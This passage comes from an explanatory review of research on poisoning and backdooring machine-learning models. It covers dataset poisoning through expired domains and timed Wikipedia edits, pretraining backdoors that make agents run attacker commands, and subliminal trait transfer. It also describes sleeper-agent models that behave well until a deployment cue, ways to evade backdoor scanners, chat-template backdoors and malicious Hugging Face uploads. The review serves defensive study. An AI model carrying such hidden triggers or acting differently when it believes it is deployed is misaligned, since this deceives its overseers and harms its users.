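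To test whether changing so few images could affect a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image-recognition model on it. Someone who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions in the index, so the researchers chose addresses whose captions already suited their purpose. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In another test, the researchers made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe for work in more than 90% of attempts.

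The method affects only people who download the images after the attacker takes over the domains. To see whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, recorded the requests, and returned an error page instead of an image. They counted a download only when one computer requested at least 90% of the listed addresses they controlled and made few unrelated requests. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

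The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, one domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. However, the search covered only two datasets and could have missed an attacker who changed a handful of images.

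### Edits timed for a snapshot

An attacker has less time on Wikipedia, where editors reverse most vandalism quickly. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes an edit just before the snapshot process copies the article. Editors may reverse the edit minutes later, but everyone who trains on that snapshot gets the malicious version.

The timing is predictable because Wikipedia copies its articles in a fixed order, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, at a pace that changes little from one snapshot to the next. Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history to estimate when each article was copied in one snapshot, then predicted when it would be copied in the next. Allowing for errors at both steps, they estimated that an attacker could predict the time to within about an hour. In their records, editors took more than an hour to undo about 32% of the edits they reversed.

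From these figures, the researchers calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot, or more than 400,000 of the about 6.5 million it had at the time. They don't expect anyone to poison that many, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans suspicious users. The percentage is more useful as an estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit would end up in the snapshot.

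The researchers made no edits. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and the result was higher than for English in 22 of them, reaching 25.3% in one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the right moment to make an edit is easier to predict. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. According to Carlini and colleagues, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot process.

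### A hash for every item

A hash of the index does not protect the images, so the maintainer computes a hash of each image when first downloading it and publishes the hash next to the image's address. The user's software later downloads the image, computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION) began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. But the paper also lists three datasets that appeared in 2023, after its first version, without cryptographic hashes.

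Publishing hashes protects users only if their software checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes but no official download program. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset, and only one of each six could check the hashes.

Strict checking also discards good data. Of the 3.3 million images that CC-3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of these matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop or recompress their images, which changes the hash. A user who insisted on an exact match would lose 62% of the images still available. Almost all of the lost images were probably harmless, since the researchers searched the same dataset for malicious images and found none.

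A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep many of these images from being discarded. COYO-700M's maintainers provide one for each image. But an attacker can adjust a malicious image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check does not reliably stop attacks.

Even an exact hash match proves only that an item has not changed since someone hashed it. If an attacker takes over a domain and replaces an image after the first download but before the hashing, the published hash will match the attacker's image. The hash of a Wikipedia snapshot confirms that a user has the same copy as everyone else, including any vandalism in it. Maintainers therefore need to hash each item when they first download it, and inspect it then if they can.

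Checking every item takes time, especially when a developer repeats the check before each use. Training programs also shuffle items from several sources together, so one hash per dataset cannot verify a mixed batch. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system therefore attaches a hash to each item and checks the data on the GPU as it loads. In their comparison, this was up to 180 times as fast as checking on a CPU.

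One of the hashing methods in Sentry combines the hashes of individual items by addition:

$$H(A \cup B) = H(A) + H(B)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are sets with no items in common, and $H$ is the combined hash of a set. The software can add the hashes in any order, so it can process many items at once. A maintainer who replaces one item can subtract its old hash and add the new one without reprocessing the rest of the dataset. The system assumes that the provider's computers are secure when the provider signs the data, so it does not detect poison already in the data.

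A dishonest maintainer, or someone who has broken into the maintainer's account, could also give different versions of an index to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording addresses, captions and hashes in a public log so that users can confirm they all have the same version.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large language models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of the size of its training data.

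A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The models normally received about 20 tokens of text per weight. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

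The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The effect was still about equally strong, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The team measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is from one token to the next. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

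The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in the team's other experiments. In one, they continued training Pythia, an existing open model, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the result.

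Models are easy to teach to produce gibberish, but this behaviour is not very useful to most attackers. Anthropic describes the main finding as applying to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In Pythia, the backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

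In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine. They poisoned only the initial training text and kept all later training clean.

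The backdoor survived when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the malicious command in about half of all tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 93% of prompts. With the other trigger, the command appeared at least once in 32 tries for only about 10% of prompts. Without a trigger, the model almost never produced the command, and it did as well as a clean model on ordinary tests, so someone testing its abilities would have had no reason to suspect it.

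With 250 documents, none of the models produced the command. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the behaviour was harder to learn and had to survive more training. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each rather than 1,680. But even with 2,500 of them, slightly more text in total than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, the models produced the command for at most 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents cannot be assumed to be enough for every kind of backdoor.

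Larger models were no safer in these experiments. When three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, the smallest produced the command for 13% of prompts, the middle one for 52% and the largest for 93%. Hu and colleagues ran only one model for each of the tests with fewer documents, so the small differences between those results may be due to chance.

### From web comments to training data

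In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set. An outsider would have to get them past the web crawlers and filters that developers use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on an ordinary web page would get through.

They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, so nothing appeared on a live website. When they converted the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of those remained after the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed:

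$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

This is about 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus (0.067%). An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. They did not measure how often websites' spam protection would block such comments, and other developers may filter more strictly.

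They link the 250 comments to the 250 documents that had been enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments, but the two are hardly equivalent. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, for a total of fewer than 10,000 words, while the poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, this gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. The largest model kept less than 15% of the effect, and the smallest kept about 40%.

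Larger models therefore lost more of the poison's effect here, whereas in the experiments with agents they kept more of it. The behaviours were quite different, and later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a specific response to a trigger. Neither group tested models close to the size of today's best, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for those.

Developers could reduce the risk by removing comments when they convert web pages to text, or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Some already use a model to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

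### Traits passed on through generated text

Filters look for suspicious content, but text written by one model may influence another without containing any. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They gave one model (the teacher) a trait, had it produce unrelated text and fine-tuned another model (the student) on that text. For example, a student could pick up a teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers the teacher had produced.

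The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. It almost disappeared when the researchers trained a Qwen model on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. This dependence offers only limited protection on a hub, because so many models there are built from a few popular base models.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later found that traits could also pass between unrelated models. They had models write short answers to the questions in Alpaca while favouring a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that mentioned or visibly praised the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name favourites, Llama-3.1-8B gave the intended kind of answer for Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3-14B did so 96% of the time. The same models trained on clean answers never did. The effect was much weaker for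 Catholicism, at 40% and 12%.

These answers were ordinary text, though some contained faint clues to the bias. For example, a filter given information about the attack removed a party checklist from the pro-British data because it included "bin liners". But the bias still passed on after such filtering, and even after another model had paraphrased every answer. The researchers tried eleven defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the bias from passing on. Testing the finished models sometimes revealed the bias, but less often when the bias appeared only after a password.

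In most of these tests, every answer came from a biased teacher, which would be unusual in a merged dataset. When the researchers added clean answers, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than the percentage.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made data poisoning more effective. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but never when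 it mentioned any of the other names they tried.

A student trained only on the poisoned lists could associate German with either the name Michael or the task of writing lists, because the name and the task always appeared together. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training favours the link with the task, which has no visible effect when Michael asks for a story. The ordinary lists show the same task without any influence from German, so adding them leads the student to associate German with the name.

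The total amount of training does not explain the result, because training on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, and adding unrelated material weakened the effect.

A shared base model was not always necessary. In another test, the researchers trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the answer was one of 208 names that have gone out of use since the 19th century. At most 10% of the models' answers to Michael then sounded like they were from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised the share to 72% in one model and 77% in another.

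Given these results, a developer who merges datasets from a hub could train a small model on each one separately, find nothing wrong and still create a backdoor by combining them. Testing the merged collection would be more informative, but the developer would also have to try the right trigger to find the backdoor. Clean data made little difference in some experiments, weakened the poison in others and strengthened it in these, so a low percentage of poison does not by itself make a dataset safe.

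### Records of origin and licence

When tests cannot rule out poisoning, knowing who made a dataset, from what and how matters more. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that more than 70% of licences on popular hosting sites were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. People often copy, combine and rename datasets, and the original terms can get lost each time.

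A wrong licence is a legal problem and does not suggest tampering, but it does show that the hosting page is an unreliable record. Someone who cannot trace a dataset to its original publisher to learn its licence also cannot ask that publisher for a hash.

Audits of this kind take a lot of human work. For their study of model downloads, Longpre and colleagues, including several members of the Initiative, paid annotators $25 an hour and regularly reviewed the annotations to keep accuracy above 90%. The annotators could cover only a small fraction of the hub's models.

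A standard format would automate part of this work. MLCommons, an industry group, released one called Croissant in 2024, and hubs including Hugging Face and Kaggle support it. A Croissant file describes a dataset's source, licence, files and fields in a form that software can read, and it can include a hash of each file. For an index such as LAION-400M, a hash of the index file would not cover the images it links to. The publisher also supplies the description, and software that reads it cannot check whether it is true.

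Graf and colleagues point out that the makers of fully open models publish their data sources and filtering tools, so before posting poisoned text, an attacker could check whether it is likely to get through the filters. Keeping these details secret makes that harder, but it also prevents outsiders from searching the data for poison or tracing a fault to its source.

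## Hidden behaviour in altered models: theory and experiments

Besides poisoning the training data, a malicious publisher can put a backdoor into a model by manipulating the training process, editing the weights directly or choosing the files that accompany them. Anyone who downloads the model can examine the weights and all the accompanying files. Researchers have studied whether this is enough to find the tampering, both by proving limits on what an examiner can detect and by planting backdoors and looking for them.

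### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate when the bank tests it on applications it has kept aside. But the company has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, for example in the last digits of the amount, gets the loan approved. Only the company can work out the right change, which it sells to applicants.

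Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. The first, black-box undetectability, means that the backdoor is hidden from anyone who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They showed how to add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof relies on digital signatures and holds as long as nobody can forge them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training by the buyer.

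A white-box undetectable backdoor is hidden even from someone who has every weight and all the training data. The researchers' proofs that such backdoors exist cover only two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features and one with a single layer of random internal units. Training either kind begins by drawing random numbers, and the attacker tampers only with those. The proofs assume that no computer can solve two mathematical problems in a reasonable time. One concerns short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, and the other concerns a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

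In these proofs, "undetectable" means that no efficient program can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. Someone with unlimited computing time might still find it.

### How far the proof reaches

Neither white-box model resembles a modern language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof compares the altered weights with clean ones drawn from a known random distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a large trained model's weights, and the passage of signals through many layers further complicates the analysis. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general.

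In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that people can't learn its secrets by reading its code. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that this technique is far from practical. Even the clean models in the 2024 proof have to contain scrambled programs, so the result does not describe the models people download today.

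Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. Someone without the key could efficiently make inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's, so the key gave its owner no real advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for networks with many layers. Its owner can produce pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, which could make a harmful input pass for a harmless one. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered model from a clean one. However, the design requires the first layer to be a fixed random compression of the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The researchers demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing.

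All these attackers control the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. The rule affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn it too.

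Suppose the backdoored model misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and misbehaves on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are triggers, the defender's copy of the rule has an error rate of at most

$$\varepsilon_1 p + \varepsilon_0 (1-p)$$

The copy is therefore about as accurate as the backdoor itself, so an attacker cannot use examples to teach a model a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn from examples.

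Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights, using one secret rule that was easy to learn and one that was hard. With the easy rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85–93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had learned nothing that applied to new ones.

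The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, but someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has none. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing search method, which requires knowing the attacker's intended output. This worked when the trigger had few parts but mostly failed when it had ten. The proof also does not apply when a publisher edits the weights directly, so it is more reassuring about poisoned datasets than about malicious uploads.

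### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the original theorem, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They adapted a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with $n$ hours but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants $x + y$ can pick a random number $u$, ask for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then ask for the sum of the two answers:

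$$P(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u))$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the result is $x + y$ if all three answers are right, which happens about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the most common result, which soon becomes reliable. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one pair of numbers would gain little, because the program would almost never receive that pair.

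The researchers proved that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern. The answers might be close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a small decision tree. The methods need only the model's outputs, so a customer could in principle use them on a closed service. But nobody knows of such a pattern for correct replies to arbitrary chat questions, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

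In practice, defenders cannot yet be sure that they have removed a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its teams could reduce the effect of a known backdoor, but the problem of removing it completely without damaging the model's normal performance remained unsolved.

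### Sleeper agents and scanners

In the best-known experiment on language models, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a cue suggested that they were in real use. When the cue appeared, some models repeated a hostile sentence and others wrote code with security holes. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour even made the backdoor harder to detect. Researchers call such models sleeper agents and still use the hostile sentence and the insecure code to test detectors.

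One early detector was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 99% at detecting when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, where guessing would score 50%. A probe can flag misbehaviour when it occurs, but it does not find the trigger in advance. It might also fail on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

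Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to find backdoor triggers in a model before anyone uses it. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce pieces of its training text, then collects the fragments that recur. It ranks these by how much they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change its usual answer. It then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour.

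The scanner often succeeds with only part of the trigger. In some of the models, a single token from the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor. An attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

The researchers tested 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. They also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the same models. BAIT looks for a fixed output that the attacker chose, while ICLScan requires the harmful behaviour to be known beforehand.

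| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier scanners did worse in Microsoft's tests than their developers had reported. The company was comparing its own scanner with rivals, mostly on models it had poisoned itself, and it gave 39 of the 41 models the same trigger and the same target sentence. The results therefore show that its scanner works across different models, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles different backdoors.

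The insecure-code backdoor was harder to find because its output varies. The scanner still detected five of six such models, where detection meant finding a candidate trigger that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In one case, the candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but had a similar effect.

Backdoors that respond to a subject or a tone have no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the basic assumption behind Microsoft's scanner on one such backdoor. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The sampling was simpler than the scanner's, so this was not a full test of the tool. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this type when they already knew the harmful behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors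 but failed in more realistic settings.

The IARPA programme reached a similar view of which detection methods work. Searching for the trigger was arguably its most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it took a lot of computing power. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster and did best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces of tampering became too faint to stand out. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for today's largest language models.

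The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and someone could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate backdoor. A scanner that finds a phrase with a strange effect has therefore found a fault, but not proof that someone planted it.

These detection rates don't show how common backdoors are on public hubs, because researchers planted almost all the backdoors themselves or chose models already known to contain one. If backdoored uploads are very rare, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate could flag more clean models than tampered ones.

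### Comparing a model with its parent

An examiner who has the original model can focus on what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers this way without running the suspicious model. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary. Because any fine-tuning amplifies some tokens, the method compares the result with about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original model and looks for a token that stands out.

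On two small language models, the token that Khilar's method ranked first was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. One of the models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so luck cannot explain the result. In a separate test for false alarms, an adjusted version flagged none of six clean models, while the unadjusted version had flagged two. The samples are small, and the method has not been tried on models much larger than a billion weights.

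Khilar then tested whether an attacker who knew the method could evade it by training the model to suppress the trace. The method identified the trigger in none of eight such models, while the backdoor worked as well as before and ordinary accuracy did not change. Finding the trace also does not show how to remove the backdoor. In one test, Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

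Methods like this had rarely been tested on the same backdoors, so their published scores were hard to compare. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. Some methods compared the altered model's weights with its parent's, while others compared the two models' internal activity or outputs on ordinary text. Each produced a ranked list of words meant to describe what had changed. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, for example, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

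The best method, which compared weights, listed a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this is not a detection rate. A real examiner would see only the lists and would have to decide whether anything in them was suspicious.

Comparisons of outputs and internal activity failed when the attacker had also trained the model to match its parent on ordinary prompts. Comparing weights still worked in those cases, but it failed when the attacker rearranged the model's internal units, which also disguises which model it came from. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion. An examiner could use several methods together, but an attacker could also combine the evasions.

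Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. The method had detected that fine-tuning taught the models to notice a phrase, which can happen for innocent reasons. The examiner still has to run the model to see whether the phrase causes harm.

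All of this requires the right parent model, and many uploads do not name one. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports some success without it. The researchers had AI systems inspect one model at a time, without a clean copy or any hint about the backdoor. The AI systems could identify models whose weights had been edited directly, and so could a simpler statistical test based on the patterns they had noticed. The test set had 35 edited models and 31 clean ones, but all the edited ones came from three base models and a single editing method, so it is unclear how well the same patterns would reveal other kinds of tampering.

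### Harm from outside the tested weights

Tests can also miss harmful behaviour because many people run a quantised copy of a model, while its developers and outside researchers may have tested only the original. Quantisation rounds the weights slightly, usually with little effect on behaviour. But an attacker can prepare the original weights so that the model behaves well at full precision and harmfully after quantisation. The earlier paper *Mind the Gap* demonstrated such an attack on files in the GGUF format.

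Liu and Tsai explain why repeating the conversion would not reveal this attack. The person who quantised the model may have done so honestly, and then anyone who follows the same steps gets the same harmful file. The fault is in the original weights, though testing them may not show it. Users therefore need test results for the exact quantised version they plan to run.

An attacker can also change the chat template, which prepares each conversation for the model, without altering the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in templates that took effect only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. They tested 18 models from seven families on four inference engines, the programs that run a model. The phrase cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models inserted a web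 address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent.

Altered templates also made AI agents misuse their tools in two benchmarks totalling 3,868 runs. They got past every defence the benchmarks offered against hidden instructions. A scanner that reads only the weights would find nothing, because the publisher's weights are unchanged. But a template is much easier to inspect than billions of weights, because it is a short program that a person can read or compare with the original.

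In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split the tampering between two files to make it harder to spot. One was a settings file, and the other was a wrapper, a script that formats the user's prompt and the model's reply. Each file could look harmless when checked separately. The wrapper altered the model's reply only when the two files matched and a secret key was present.

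The experiments tested this attack on 15 open and closed models, using harmless changes, mainly a visible banner added to the reply. In the five models studied most closely, the change appeared in 91–100% of replies. Tools that inspected the files or filtered the output reduced that rate to 68–80%. Signing the weights but not the two altered files left the rate at 75–82%, while signing the whole bundle blocked the attack. A signature on the whole bundle protects users from someone who alters an honest publisher's files, but a dishonest publisher could sign the altered bundle.

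The range of models adds less to the evidence than it seems to, because the wrapper changes the reply after the model has finished, so almost any model would give a similar result. The attack also requires someone to supply the secret key on the machine where the software runs, so the attacker must already have some access to the victim's system or have persuaded the victim to install the key. The experiment is most useful for showing that checking each file separately can miss what the files do together.

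### Testing open and closed models

Most of these experiments involve models that anyone can alter and upload again, so they might seem to favour closed services. Supporters of open weights can reply that the same access makes detection possible. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that its scanner needs the model's files and does not work on models available only through an online service. The company that runs such a service can scan its own model, but its customers have to trust it to do so and to report the results honestly.

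This is a good argument for releasing weights, but it does not make any particular download safe. Someone has to run the tests, and developers' code rarely includes even a simple hash check. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a broader defence. Attackers can also run published scanners and adjust a backdoored model until it passes, then upload it.

A downloaded model's file stays the same, which gives defenders one lasting advantage. If someone develops a better detector next year, anyone with a copy of the model can run it on the weights they have been using. Customers of a closed service would need the company to have kept the old version and be willing to test it.

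## Reported attacks on model and dataset hubs

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in those experiments. Most of the attackers whom security companies have caught on public hubs used a simpler method, uploading an ordinary malicious program labelled as a model and waiting for somebody to run it. These cases show which defences fail in practice, but they are a skewed sample because most of the reports come from companies that sell security products, and each company tends to find the kind of attack its tools are designed to detect.

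### Early malicious models

In February 2024, the software-security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, mostly in formats that can run code when someone opens them. One gave a stranger remote control of any machine that loaded it.

A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Each contained code that connected the user's machine to an address chosen by the attacker. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format, which probably explains why the scanner missed them. The files were also damaged, but Python follows the instructions in a pickle file in order, so the malicious code at the start could run before Python reached the damaged part and reported an error.

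ReversingLabs reported the two models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to detect threats in broken files. The models probably did little harm, because they did not imitate a well-known model and PyTorch's usual loading function could not open files compressed in that way. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the technique.

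### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Another repository named Privacy Filter soon appeared on Hugging Face under an account called Open-OSS. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its description matched OpenAI's almost word for word, except for added instructions to copy the folder and run a setup script.

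On Windows, the script fetched a program that took screenshots and collected browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other services. The program ran once and left nothing behind to restart it, so a victim who looked later might have found little. The script got its instructions from a public text-sharing page that the attackers could edit, so they could change what victims installed without changing any file on Hugging Face or its hash.

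The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By then it had topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Hugging Face disabled the repository.

Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script. The download figure doesn't show how many did, because the attackers probably generated many of the downloads themselves and a download alone did not start the program. The inflated figure still helped the attackers by putting the repository in front of more people and making it look as though thousands of others had already tried it.

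HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository to treat the whole machine as compromised and wipe it before logging into anything. Victims also had to replace every password and key stored on the machine. Changing passwords alone was not enough, because a stolen browser session can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second login step.

Six more repositories, all from one other account, contained a similar script and had names like those of popular Qwen and DeepSeek models. HiddenLayer also found that one of the attackers' servers had distributed a program linked to an earlier attack through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer suggested that the same people might be working across several software registries, though a shared server is only modest evidence of that.

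### Account names that change hands

Visitors could have seen from the account name that the fake Privacy Filter did not come from OpenAI. This check works only if the name still belongs to whoever earned its reputation.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the abandoned name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that requested the original model by name would then download the replacement. The researchers found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, registered them, and uploaded models that gave them access to the environments where the services ran those models.

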